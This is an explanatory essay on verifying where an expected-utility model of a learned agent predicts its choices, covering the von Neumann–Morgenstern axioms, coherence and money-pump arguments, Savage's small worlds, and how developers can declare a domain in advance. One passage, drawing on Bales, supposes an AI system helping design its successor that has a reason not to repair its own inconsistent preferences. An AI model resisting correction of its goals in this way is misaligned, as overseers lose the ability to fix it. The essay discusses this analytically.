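# Specifying and verifying where an expected-utility model of a learned agent holds

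## What does an expected-utility model of an agent say?

An expected-utility model describes an agent as if it always chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use such models for consumers and investors. AI researchers use them for learned agents, which acquire their behaviour through training rather than explicit programming. The model can fit an agent closely in one kind of setting and badly in another. For example, a language model might trade price against delivery time quite consistently in a short multiple-choice question but not when it shops through a web browser. Anyone who wants to rely on the expected-utility model therefore needs to know where it holds, preferably before the agent is deployed.

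### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

The theory starts from a list of outcomes, the things that can happen in the end and that matter to the chooser. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a given probability; a sure thing is a lottery with only one outcome. A utility function *u* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If option *L* yields outcome *o*ₖ with probability *p*ₖ, its expected utility is

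$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(o_k)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, since the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home has utility 10 on a dry day and 0 in the rain. Taking it therefore has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are instead 4 for taking the umbrella, 8 for walking dry without it and 2 for getting wet, the order of the outcomes is the same, but the walker leaves the umbrella at home, because leaving it has expected utility 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it has 4.

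Predicting choices under risk therefore requires knowing the distances between outcomes as well as their ranking, and lotteries are the usual way to measure those distances. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This person is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until they are indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, and Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. If Amsterdam is instead assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so a single utility number means nothing on its own, and comparing one agent's numbers with another's requires further assumptions.

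### The four axioms

The holiday example takes for granted that people value lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked what an agent's preferences must be like for that to hold. They arrived at conditions that textbooks now usually state as four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
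- Transitivity: if *B* is at least as good as *A* in the agent's ranking, and *C* at least as good as *B*, then *C* is at least as good as *A*.
- Continuity: if *B* lies between *A* and *C* in the ranking, some lottery between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*. (The measurement of Bangkok depends on this.)
- Independence: if *B* is at least as good as *A*, this stays true after someone mixes both with the same third option in the same proportion.

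A lottery can be built from a finite list of outcomes, and its prizes can be further lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over all such lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. That function is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, a utility function therefore represents them, whether or not the agent calculates anything. A single genuine violation of any axiom rules out every utility function over those outcomes, which is why *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) could turn the four axioms into a test battery for language models.

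Testing for completeness requires first deciding what "preference" means. Some economists equate preference with choice, in which case any agent that is forced to choose satisfies completeness automatically, including a language model that must answer A or B. If preference instead means a judgement about which option is better, an agent may be unable to compare some options, and completeness can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls completeness more compelling when the options are similar, as investment portfolios are, than when someone must weigh two additional literate people against two additional people who live to sixty. This is one reason to expect an expected-utility model to do better over a narrow range of options than over everything an agent might face.

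The theorem also assumes the probabilities are given. Outside the laboratory, an agent seldom knows them and has to act on its own estimates. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to this case in 1954 for what he called small worlds, which are simplified decision problems with a full list of states, acts and consequences. The modeller then has to infer both the agent's utilities and its beliefs. For example, an agent that avoids a supplier may put a low value on the supplier's goods, or it may overestimate the chance of a late delivery.

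### Norm, prediction and mechanism

People use expected-utility models in different ways. As a norm, such a model is advice about how to choose, and ignoring the advice doesn't refute it. As a prediction, it is a claim about which options an agent will pick, whatever process produces the choice. As an account of mechanism, it is the much stronger claim that the agent has utilities and degrees of belief and combines them internally to make its choices. The predictive use matters most directly to a developer deciding whether to deploy an agent.

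Expected utility theory has had mixed success in predicting people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the theory makes faulty predictions about many real-life choices, but leaves open whether people ought to follow it. Its companion entry, *Descriptive Decision Theory*, surveys the best-known failures and some proposed replacements.

Predicting an agent's choices correctly does not establish how the agent makes them. If an expected-utility model fits the choices using degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, another model can fit them using degrees of belief that break those laws and a rule other than maximising expected utility. Both models yield the same choices, so we cannot tell from the choices which one describes the agent.

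Some philosophers think a descriptive model must still capture the mechanism behind an agent's choices. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. He argues that the mentalistic reading is preferable for descriptive purposes and that the behaviouristic one is essential for normative purposes. A related practical worry is that a utility function fitted to past choices might not predict what an agent would do in untried situations, whereas someone who knew how the agent produced its choices could work this out. We mostly lack this knowledge for learned agents, so the limits of a fitted model matter more.

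### Learned agents

Some learned agents come from reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts a system so that it collects more of a numerical reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives the objective as maximising the expected sum of rewards and connects it with the "reward hypothesis", the idea that all goals and purposes can be treated as maximising such a sum. The reward function is part of the training procedure, so it is not necessarily the agent's utility function. Developers deploy the resulting policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, and a policy that earns high reward in training may act quite differently in a new environment.

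Language models that act through tools are the other main family. Such a model first learns to predict text, then usually receives further training on human feedback or on tasks with checkable answers. It works inside an interface, which is the set of prompts, tools and control logic through which it receives a task and acts. The same model may choose differently with a different interface, so a developer has to predict the behaviour of the model and interface together.

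No one can read a utility function off the code in either family. The files contain instructions for a neural network's arithmetic and a list of numbers set by training, often billions of them, but no line pairs outcomes with utilities. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that if an agent maximises the expectation of a utility function explicitly represented inside it, that function must be fairly simple, and he would expect it to lead to goal-directed behaviour most of the time. Nothing similar follows if observers merely find that they can model an agent as a maximiser. Observers of learned agents are normally in this second position and have to infer utilities from choices.

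### Why outcomes have to be fixed first

Choices alone turn out to be compatible with far too much. Take any agent that acts deterministically and write down its policy as a table, with the action it takes after every possible history, where a history is everything that the agent has observed and done so far. Shah then defines

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

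The agent collects 1 at every step, so it collects 100 over a hundred steps, and an agent that departs from the policy even once collects less. The original agent therefore maximises *U*, whatever its policy is. The same construction works with complete histories, if the utility function assigns 1 to the histories that the agent produces and 0 to all others.

Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Ronny Fernandez, in a *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), argues that every object in the universe also perfectly maximises a utility function, the one that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. This includes a stone rolling downhill. These functions predict nothing, because one has to know the behaviour already to write them down.

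This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, whose axioms constrain how choices relate to one another when the same outcomes appear in several lotteries. A complete history occurs once, and if every choice leads to an outcome that appears in no other choice, no two choices can conflict. In a deterministic world, an observer can always rank the history that happened above one that did not. Shah notes that the theorem becomes more interesting when outcomes are states of the world at a particular time, but that utilities over such states cannot capture everything people care about.

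People disagree about what the construction implies for advanced AI. Fernandez thinks Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goals, and AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* takes up the same theme in its title. This disagreement is about which agents will come to exist, and it does not make an unrestricted utility function testable.

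The problem also arises in milder forms when outcomes are described in less detail than complete histories. Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in the early 1950s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents using a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a lottery that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 dollars on 66 and nothing on one. If both options instead pay nothing on those 66 tickets, many of the same people prefer 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets to 2,400 dollars on 34. This pair of preferences violates independence, because the two choices differ only in what both options pay on the 66 tickets. A defender can reply that winning nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 dollars is a different outcome, "nothing, with regret". If outcomes are described that way, the preferences no longer violate independence.

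The reply may well be right about people, but modellers can't be free to use it without limits. Suppose that a purchasing agent buys paper from whichever of two suppliers, X or Y, is listed first, at unchanged prices. If the outcomes are "paper from X" and "paper from Y", no strict preference between the suppliers fits both choices. A modeller can include list position in the outcome, and that might even be a fair description of an agent biased towards the top of the list. But if the modeller may add features such as list position or the wording of the prompt whenever the model fails to fit a choice, no observation could count against the model.

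According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists respond in two ways to the worry that expected utility theory fits every agent. Some restrict what can count as part of an outcome, either by trading fit against simplicity or by limiting which differences an agent may reasonably care about. Others accept that the theory fits everyone and use it to organise an agent's desires and beliefs, not to test the agent. Only the first response helps with prediction, and the restriction has to be set before the agent chooses.

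### Domain of validity and declared domain

A testable expected-utility model has a fixed list of outcomes and a utility function over them. If the task doesn't include probabilities, the model also needs a rule for assigning them. It needs a tolerance, which is a limit on how often the agent may depart from the prediction. With two options, a coin toss matches the agent's choice half the time, so a tolerance near 50 percent would be useless. Finally, the model needs a set of contexts. A context is everything that surrounds a choice: the task, the options, the information, the agent's role and the interface.

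For a context *c*, let *e*(*c*) be the probability that the agent picks an option other than one that the model ranks highest, and let *ε* be the tolerance. The domain of validity is the set of contexts in which the model does in fact predict well enough:

$$V = \{\, c : e(c) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The declared domain *D* is the set of contexts for which the developer states in advance that the model will hold. Verification means checking whether *D* lies inside *V*.

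The agent and the model determine *V*, and nobody ever knows it completely. It changes when the developer retrains the agent or refits the utility function, so both have to stay fixed during testing. The developer chooses *D*. Leaving out part of *V* means forgoing some good predictions, while including cases outside *V* means people will rely on predictions that fail.

Requiring *D* to lie inside *V* is stricter than requiring a low average error across *D*. An agent that always departs from the model in 4 percent of the declared contexts, and never in the rest, has an average error of 4 percent. It would pass a test that allows an average error of up to 5 percent, even though part of *D* lies outside *V*.

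Suppose the purchasing agent's developer removes its bias towards the top of the list and declares a domain of office supplies, orders under 500 dollars and at most five offers, all in a single table, with a tolerance of 5 percent. Suppose the agent actually follows the model for table orders up to 2,000 dollars, but clicks on the first sponsored link whenever it shops through a browser. The declaration is then sound. If the developer had written only "orders under 500 dollars", the declared domain would have included browser purchases, which are outside the domain of validity, and no number of successful tests with tables would have revealed the error.

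## Where do decision theorists say the model applies?

Decision theorists disagree about where expected utility theory applies. Some expect it to describe any sufficiently capable agent in almost every situation, arguing that an agent that departs from it can give something up and get nothing in return. Savage thought his version should be applied only to small worlds. Experimental economists have proposed further conditions, such as that the people being studied have practice and are paid enough.

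### The exploitation argument

The case for applying the theory widely starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The diner then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, both for free, and ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Any transitive ranking of the toppings would have prevented the loss.

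The same reasoning can produce numbers as well as rankings. Yudkowsky's next example is a hospital administrator with 100 million dollars who wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can pay a million dollars for a liver transplant that saves one child, or 10,000 dollars for hygiene training that saves an expected hundred patients. If he buys the transplant and turns down the training, he could save more lives by moving the money. If no such move would help, he acts as if he put one consistent price on a life, apart from complications with options too large for his budget. He need not have a price in mind, and his choices may fit more than one. If he accepts every option that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life, rejects every option above 600,000, and has no options in between, any price between those two figures fits his choices.

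Yudkowsky concludes that if we can view an agent as doing as well as possible at anything, we can also view it as giving consistent relative weights to the things it wants. He admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. But he adds that people may be unable to spot the mistakes of a much more powerful machine, so it may make sense for them to treat it as coherent anyway. Treating it as coherent doesn't help much with prediction, because observers who can't tell whether an agent has chosen badly often can't work out which option its utility function ranks highest. In those cases they can't use the model to make a prediction they could check.

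Critics have also asked which theorem the argument relies on. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies or exploitation. The reason to satisfy its axioms has to come from money-pump arguments. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that the essay never mentions that theorem and relies on others. On either reading, the argument still has to show that an agent will not behave in a way that could lose it money, and the most careful criticism concerns that step.

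### What survives of it

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales sets out the argument as three premises about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and rejects all three. AGI here means AI systems roughly comparable to humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The first premise is that an agent violating any of the four axioms is open to a series of trades that guarantees a loss. The second is that AGI will not be open to such trades. The third is that knowing AGI acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

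The first premise is hard to defend for the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, but will never accept any chance of *C*, however small, to get *A* instead of *B*. Let *A*⁻ be *A* minus one penny, and suppose the agent still prefers *A*⁻ to *B*. This agent will pay the penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of *C*, and will pay the same penny to avoid a 0.01 percent risk. Each time, the penny removes a risk of *C*, so the agent suffers no guaranteed loss, though its choice may look foolish. Some designers might want an agent like this if *C* is a catastrophe that they regard as infinitely bad. According to Bales, who draws on Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the literature contains exploitability arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence but none for continuity. He suggests that modellers could assume continuity to keep the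 model simple, as long as they remember that they have assumed it.

The second premise rests on the effort that will go into making AGI competent. Developers will work on it, weaker systems will lose out to stronger ones, and AI systems will help to improve their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all this should make AGI less exploitable. Bales grants the argument some force but doubts that these pressures will make AGI completely unexploitable. Company boards face fierce competition, and many still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer *X* to *Y*, Bob and Carol prefer *Y* to *Z*, and Carol and Alice prefer *Z* to *X*. Each member can have transitive preferences while the board prefers *X* to *Y*, *Y* to *Z* and *Z* to *X*. Companies presumably keep voting because nobody exploits these cycles, or because the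 benefits of voting outweigh the harm from being exploitable.

Running a money pump on someone is quite hard. The exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods to trade. An exploiter who can do all this can often do better by lying to the agent or threatening it, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against either. Making an agent immune to money pumps also takes work that could have improved it in some other way, such as its understanding of financial markets. Deciding by expected utility over a very detailed description of the world is computationally intractable, and some researchers say that merely behaving as if one did so is intractable too. Bales does not think this is decisive, because an agent can use a coarser description or approximate the calculation, though both have drawbacks.

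A less obvious problem arises when an AI system helps to design its own successor. Suppose the system has cyclic preferences and strictly prefers *C* to *A*, but the only way to make the successor's preferences transitive is to have it prefer *A* to *C*. A successor built this way will pay to replace *C* with *A*. The original system would regard this as paying to make things worse, so it has a reason not to repair the cycle.

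On the third premise, Bales makes the same point as Shah, that any behaviour fits some utility function. He adds that restricting the utility function isn't enough if the modeller can still choose the agent's probabilities freely. One could restrict those too, for example by requiring that they roughly track the evidence.

Bales still accepts the weaker claim that pressure to be competent will push AGI towards approximating an agent that money pumps can't exploit, especially in situations it is likely to meet, and even more in those where exploitation is a serious risk. In a footnote he expects approximate expected-utility behaviour in environments similar to the training environment, since that is where current methods apply their pressure. This forecast is about systems that nobody has built, but it suggests a hypothesis that the developer of an existing agent can test. For instance, the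 purchasing agent's choices might fit the model best on the kinds of order that were most common in its training. The forecast gives no threshold for how similar a new environment has to be, so the developer would still have to find out how far the fit extends.

### The comparison with gravity

The model's limits came up in the comments on Raemon's *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a LessWrong post about why it is hard to build AI systems that accept correction. One commenter called the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorems the best available for modelling rational agents. The commenter wrote that rejecting their conclusions because they might not be the final word would be like rejecting a prediction of Newton's theory of gravity because the theory has holes. Expected utility has been a foundation for game theory and much of microeconomics.

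Another commenter replied that Newton's theory is very accurate in nearly every everyday situation on Earth, and that where it fails, we can prove that it does. But humans, other animals and language models routinely depart from utility maximisation in ordinary life, and rule-following or context-triggered habits often explain their behaviour better. We have no simple rule for when we can use the utility model with confidence. This commenter would still use it for people, but only after checking whether any known departures apply in that context, and would be wary of extreme predictions, such as that someone will break a deeply held moral rule for a tiny gain.

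A physicist can estimate the error in a Newtonian calculation from the speeds and gravitational fields involved, before making any measurement, but nobody can do this for an expected-utility model of a language model. Knowing the task, the prompt and the tools isn't enough to calculate how often the agent will depart from the prediction, so someone has to measure the error in each context.

One participant in the discussion said that the theory had made many accurate predictions in game theory and microeconomics. Another questioned this and asked for three examples. Someone also suggested that a better comparison would be the classical theory of radiation from hot bodies, which works at long wavelengths but predicts infinite energy at short ones. Both comparisons are with theories that work within limits, but they differ in how bad the errors are outside those limits. That difference matters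 a great deal to anyone reasoning from today's agents to much more powerful ones.

### Savage's small worlds

In 1954, Savage limited his own theory to small worlds, where people can always follow the proverb "look before you leap" because they can examine every possible development in advance. In a large world they can't, and must sometimes follow another proverb, "cross that bridge when you come to it". In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside a small world, and complains that many economists now treat it as the only rational way to decide anything.

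Binmore, an economist and game theorist, compares people who apply the expected-utility model everywhere to people who apply Euclid's geometry everywhere. The angles of a triangle in a field add up to 180 degrees as closely as anyone can measure, but those of a triangle covering a large part of the Earth's surface add up to much more. Euclid's axioms work well in the setting he made them for, but measuring triangles in fields would not show where the axioms stop working.

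The reason for the restriction is that Savage's axioms demand only that an agent's decisions be consistent with one another. They don't require its beliefs to be accurate. Binmore asks why anyone should value consistency so highly, given that physicists live with two theories, quantum theory and relativity, that contradict each other where they overlap but predict accurately in their own domains. On his reading, Savage valued it because the search for consistency forces people to use everything they know. His account of how someone should arrive at probabilities goes roughly like this:

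1. List the possible future courses of events.
2. For each of them, ask what you would believe after experiencing it.
3. These imagined beliefs will probably conflict, so revise them, giving more weight to the judgements you trust more, until they fit together.
4. Work out the single set of starting probabilities from which all the revised beliefs follow by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

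The starting probabilities therefore come last. When Maurice Allais showed Savage that his answers to the Allais problem were inconsistent, Savage similarly revised them until they were consistent. The procedure is possible only if the list in the first step is complete and short enough to work through. If something happens that wasn't on the list, the agent has to rethink what could happen, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify how. Binmore has proposed a different decision rule for use after such a surprise.

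Expected-utility theory can fail to describe people's choices even in a small world. Daniel Ellsberg's problem uses an urn with 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in unknown proportion. Binmore admits that this urn is about as small as a world can get. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if black were less likely than red. Most would also rather bet on "black or white" than on "red or white", as if black were more likely than red. No assignment of probabilities to the colors fits both choices.

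Binmore answers that experimenters have often presented the urn problem in a way that makes it large. For instance, subjects may suspect that the experimenter is secretly controlling the draw, and then their problem includes much more than the urn. When Binmore and two colleagues presented the problem in a small-world setting, they found very little aversion to unknown probabilities, and two other studies he cites also found little. Even then, expected utility theory did not do well unless the experimenters also screened the subjects. One study excluded people who couldn't simplify a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries, and another excluded people who answered differently when only the wording changed. Binmore concludes that both the world and the class of agents have to be restricted, and adds that most worlds of interest are large and most people are irrational much of the time.

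The screening would be circular if it selected subjects by the same choices the theory is then tested on, for example by keeping only those whose bets on the urn fit expected utility and then reporting that their bets on the urn fit expected utility. But whether people who pass a test on wording also bet consistently is an empirical question. A developer can screen a learned agent in the same way, provided that the screening test and the later predictions concern different choices.

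### When the fit is perfect and the probabilities are wrong

Even a model that fits every choice in a small world can be wrong about what the agent believes. Suppose an agent manages spare parts for two machines, one of which is about to fail. The older machine fails in state A and the newer one fails in state B, and the agent knows that the two states are equally likely. Part X is worth 16 in state A, where it completely repairs the older machine, and 4 in state B, where it is only a stopgap for the newer one. The agent therefore values "receive part X" at 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 = 10.

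A supplier now offers contracts that deliver the part in only one of the states. "X if A" is worth 0.5 × 16 = 8 to the agent, and "X if B" is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. An observer who sees these values and assumes that the part is always worth 10 will infer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1 and fit the values perfectly. The observer will wrongly conclude that the agent thinks the older machine is four times as likely to fail as the newer one.

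The same thing happens with any numbers. If the agent gives state *s* the probability *p*(*s*) and the part is worth *v*(*s*) there, an observer who assumes a constant value will infer

$$q(s) = \frac{p(s)\,v(s)}{\sum_t p(t)\,v(t)}$$

This equals *p*(*s*) in every state only if the part is worth the same in every state that the agent gives positive probability. The inferred numbers always add up to 1, so they look like ordinary probabilities even when they are very wrong.

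To expose the mistake, the observer needs a prize whose value depends on the state in a different way. Store credit might be worth 10 whichever machine fails:

| Contract | Worth to the agent | Worth according to the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Part X for certain | 10 | 10 |
| Part X if A | 8 | 8 |
| Part X if B | 2 | 2 |
| Credit if A | 5 | 8 |
| Credit if B | 5 | 2 |

If the supplier raises the credit in state B from 10 to 11, the agent prefers that credit to a credit of 10 in state A, by an expected utility of 5.5 to 5. The observer predicts the opposite choice, by 8 to 2.2. The observer's mistake would also show if the agent learned that the older machine had failed. The agent would then take part X over a credit worth 12, but the observer, who still values the part at 10, would expect it to take the credit.

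If every prize on offer were worth four times as much in state A as in state B, none of the agent's choices between such contracts would reveal the error. The observer's model would predict the agent's choices well in a declared domain limited to those contracts, but it would be a bad guide to the agent's beliefs. An engineer who used the figure of 0.8 to decide which machine to service first could make an expensive mistake.

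Savage discussed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). An outcome that a small world treats as final, such as receiving a part, has further consequences in the larger world, and its value depends on events that the small world leaves out. Savage saw that a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still yield probabilities that disagree with those of the larger world. He called any small world that satisfies the axioms a pseudo-microcosm, whether or not its probabilities agree. He thought such disagreement was unlikely to mislead people in practice, but he could not find a workable criterion for ruling it out. So even if an agent passes every consistency test inside a domain, the fitted probabilities and utilities may be wrong once the prizes change.

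### Practice, incentives and human choosers

Economists have debated for decades when to expect experimental subjects to behave as the theory predicts. In *Why Experiment in Economics?* (1999), Binmore gave three conditions: the problem must be simple and seem simple to the subjects, the incentives must be adequate, and the subjects must have enough time to learn by trial and error. He did not expect economic theory to predict well where these conditions fail.

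In his 1996 discovered preference hypothesis, Charles Plott suggested that people have coherent preferences but need practice to discover which choices serve them. At first they choose impulsively, and their choices may look inconsistent. With repetition and real incentives, their choices come to reflect what they want. If he is right, a laboratory subject who violates the independence axiom on the first attempt may still be learning.

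But this could excuse almost any failure, since a defender can always say that the subjects needed more practice. Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden answered Plott in 2001 by asking what kind of experiment would be fair to his hypothesis. They argued for designs in which each subject faces just one distinct task for real money, so that other tasks can't interfere with it. They reviewed such experiments and found the same violations of independence as in other studies. They concluded that the hypothesis gives no good reason to doubt that the violations are real.

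Thomas Dohmen and Georgios Gerasimou tested the effect of repetition in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (2024). Their 308 subjects, in Britain and Germany, chose five times from each menu of money lotteries and received no feedback. Significantly more of them fitted expected utility in their last 15 decisions than in their first 15, which used the same menus. Without feedback, the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from thinking the problems over or becoming familiar with them. The experiment supports Plott on the value of practice, but only about a fifth of the subjects fitted the theory throughout, even though the task was simple and repetitive.

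Only some of these conditions carry over to learned agents. Simplicity does, and a developer can control it. Incentives are harder to translate, because nobody pays a language model for its answers. The nearest equivalent is the reward during training, which ends before the test. Whether practice helps depends on the interface. If a model's parameters are fixed and every question opens a new conversation, repetition won't help, because the model retains nothing from earlier questions. If the interface keeps earlier choices in view, the model can match them, though it may then be copying its own answers rather than settling on what it prefers. A test report should therefore say which of its earlier choices the agent could see.

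### Do AI systems live in small worlds?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) claims that using expected utility theory confines AI systems to small worlds. He says that all the "narrow" AI systems of 2023 operate in such worlds and gives chatbots and search engines as examples. If he were right, the domain of validity would hardly be a problem for these systems, because they would never leave the kind of setting Savage had in mind.

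Naudé gives two main reasons. He thinks AI developers implicitly screen the agents, as Binmore wanted, by using agents that aren't human and by choosing their data and algorithms. He also says that current systems are based on the Bayesian approach, so they plan for every contingency before acting and, unlike humans, cannot put off a decision until the situation arises.

Neither reason is convincing. The experimenters Binmore cites screened people by their answers to particular questions. To learn whether language models choose consistently, we have to test them too, rather than infer it from their being machines. The claim about the Bayesian approach depends on treating the training objective as the agent's utility function. Naudé describes a neural network that learns to classify images by minimising its expected error, and counts this as maximising utility. But minimising average error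 over a set of examples is very different from Savage's procedure, in which the agent considers every possible development and revises its beliefs until they agree. Training covers the examples that the developers collected, and a user can type something that resembles none of them.

Some of the work that Naudé reports does support a narrower claim. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) modelled image classifiers as utility maximisers that lose some utility by acquiring information, and predicted the performance of 200 networks with more than 94 percent accuracy. Image classification comes close to a small world because it has a fixed list of labels and a clear standard of success. Kuriksha (2021) used reinforcement learning to model agents that decide how much to save. Agents that learned at low wealth did not save optimally after moving to high wealth, and vice versa. One would predict this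 from Bales's expectation about training environments. The result also shows that changing a single quantity can be enough to take an agent outside the range where it chooses well.

Naudé also draws the inference in the wrong direction. Savage's restriction identifies where we have good reason to use the theory, but it doesn't keep an agent inside that area. A developer who builds an agent with expected utility in mind can still connect it to the internet. A chatbot may have a narrow purpose, but nobody can list the requests it will receive or what people will do with its answers. The purchasing agent has a small world while it compares five offers in a table, because a developer can write down every option and result. Once it shops through a browser, it may find a seller offering a subscription that renews every month. If the developer's list contains only single purchases, the model doesn't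 define a utility for that offer.

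## How can a domain be written down in advance?

A developer has to write the declaration before the agent makes the choices that will test it, and in enough detail for anyone to tell whether a new case belongs to the domain. A usable declaration contains:

- The contexts covered, as ranges for every feature of a choice that might matter, such as the number of options, the size of the stakes and the language of the request.
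- The outcome description. If it lists only price and delivery date, the developer can't explain a surprising choice afterwards by the supplier's reputation.
- The utility function, or a family of functions, such as all those that trade price against delay at a constant rate.
- The source of the probabilities, which might be figures printed in the task, past frequencies or the agent's own estimates.
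- The interface version, including the model, the prompt, the tools, any memory of earlier tasks and the rule that turns the model's output into a choice.
- The tolerated error.
- The exclusions, meaning cases that fall within the stated ranges but that the developer makes no promise about.

A developer who names a family of utility functions also has to state when one member will be picked. Suppose the developer estimates the rate at which the agent trades price against delay from 200 choices, then uses that rate to predict new choices. The new choices then test one specific function. If the developer instead re-estimates the rate after every failed prediction, a wide family can be adjusted to fit many of the failures, and passing the test is much weaker evidence.

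### The promise

The parts combine into a conditional promise. Let *P* be a probability distribution over the declared domain *D*. For a context *c* drawn from *P*, let *A*(*c*) be the available options and *a* the one that the agent chooses. The developer promises that

$$\Pr_{c \sim P}\left[\max_{x \in A(c)} EU(x) - EU(a) \le \delta\right] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

In words, the expected utility of the agent's choice is within *δ* of the maximum with probability at least 1 − *ε*. The probability covers both the draw of the context and any randomness in the agent.

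The margin keeps near-ties from counting as violations. Strictly speaking, an agent that spends $501 when it could have spent $500 has violated the model, but few users would care. The developer also has to choose the margin's unit, for instance by setting one unit of utility equal to one dollar.

This promise is weaker than requiring *D* to lie inside the domain of validity, because it concerns only an average over *P*. Developers can rarely test every context, but they can estimate an average from a sample. However, the average can change a lot with *P*. Suppose a purchasing agent violates the model in 2 percent of orders under 1,000 dollars and 8 percent of larger ones. If half the test orders are large, the overall rate is 5 percent. If 80 percent of the orders in real use are large, it is 6.8 percent, although the agent is the same and every order lies inside the boundary. A separate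 promise for each range of order sizes would prevent this shift in the mix of orders from changing the promised rates, but it would require more testing.

### Fixing the boundary without looking at the choice

It should be possible to tell whether a context lies inside the domain without seeing the agent's choice. If a developer defines the domain as "wherever the model fits", the model can never fail, because any context in which the agent departs from it is counted as outside the domain. Under that definition, the model would hold for any agent, even one that chooses at random, and users would learn nothing from it until the agent had acted.

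Milder versions of the same mistake are easier to miss. A developer might exclude cases in which the agent "misread the offer" when the only evidence of misreading is the bad choice. Excluding cases based on the agent's written reasoning has a similar defect. Even if the reasoning appears before the answer, the same process produces both, so the domain's boundary would depend on the agent's own behaviour.

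Developers may still use failures to narrow the domain. Suppose the purchasing agent often chooses badly when some offers give delivery times in working days and others in calendar days. The developer can exclude orders with mixed units, because a program can detect them in the offers. But the choices that suggested the exclusion can't also be the evidence that the model holds in the narrower domain. The developer needs to draw fresh probes (choice problems used to test the agent) from that domain.

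### Prediction and permission

An agent's authorised scope is the set of things its operators allow it to do. It can be wider or narrower than the declared domain. A company might let its purchasing agent spend up to 20,000 dollars when the developer has declared that the model holds only for purchases up to 10,000 dollars. The agent may then place an order for 15,000 dollars, but the developer has not claimed that the model predicts which offer it will take. Conversely, the agent might reliably choose the cheapest supplier even when the company has barred that supplier, in which case the model would correctly predict a forbidden purchase.

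Widening the declared domain takes new tests, even if a manager has signed off on a wider authorised scope. An agent's aims may also be unacceptable even when the model fits its behaviour well. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model can satisfy all the axioms of subjective expected utility and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

### Boundaries by situation

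Engineers of automated vehicles already write down domains in advance. SAE International, an engineering association, calls them operational design domains in the 2021 edition of its standard J3016. An operational design domain is the set of operating conditions for which engineers have designed a driving automation feature, including limits on location, weather, time of day and type of road. One feature might be designed only for slow motorway traffic in fair weather. Each feature has its own domain, so a single car can have several. J3016 defines terms but doesn't require a particular domain or level of performance inside it.

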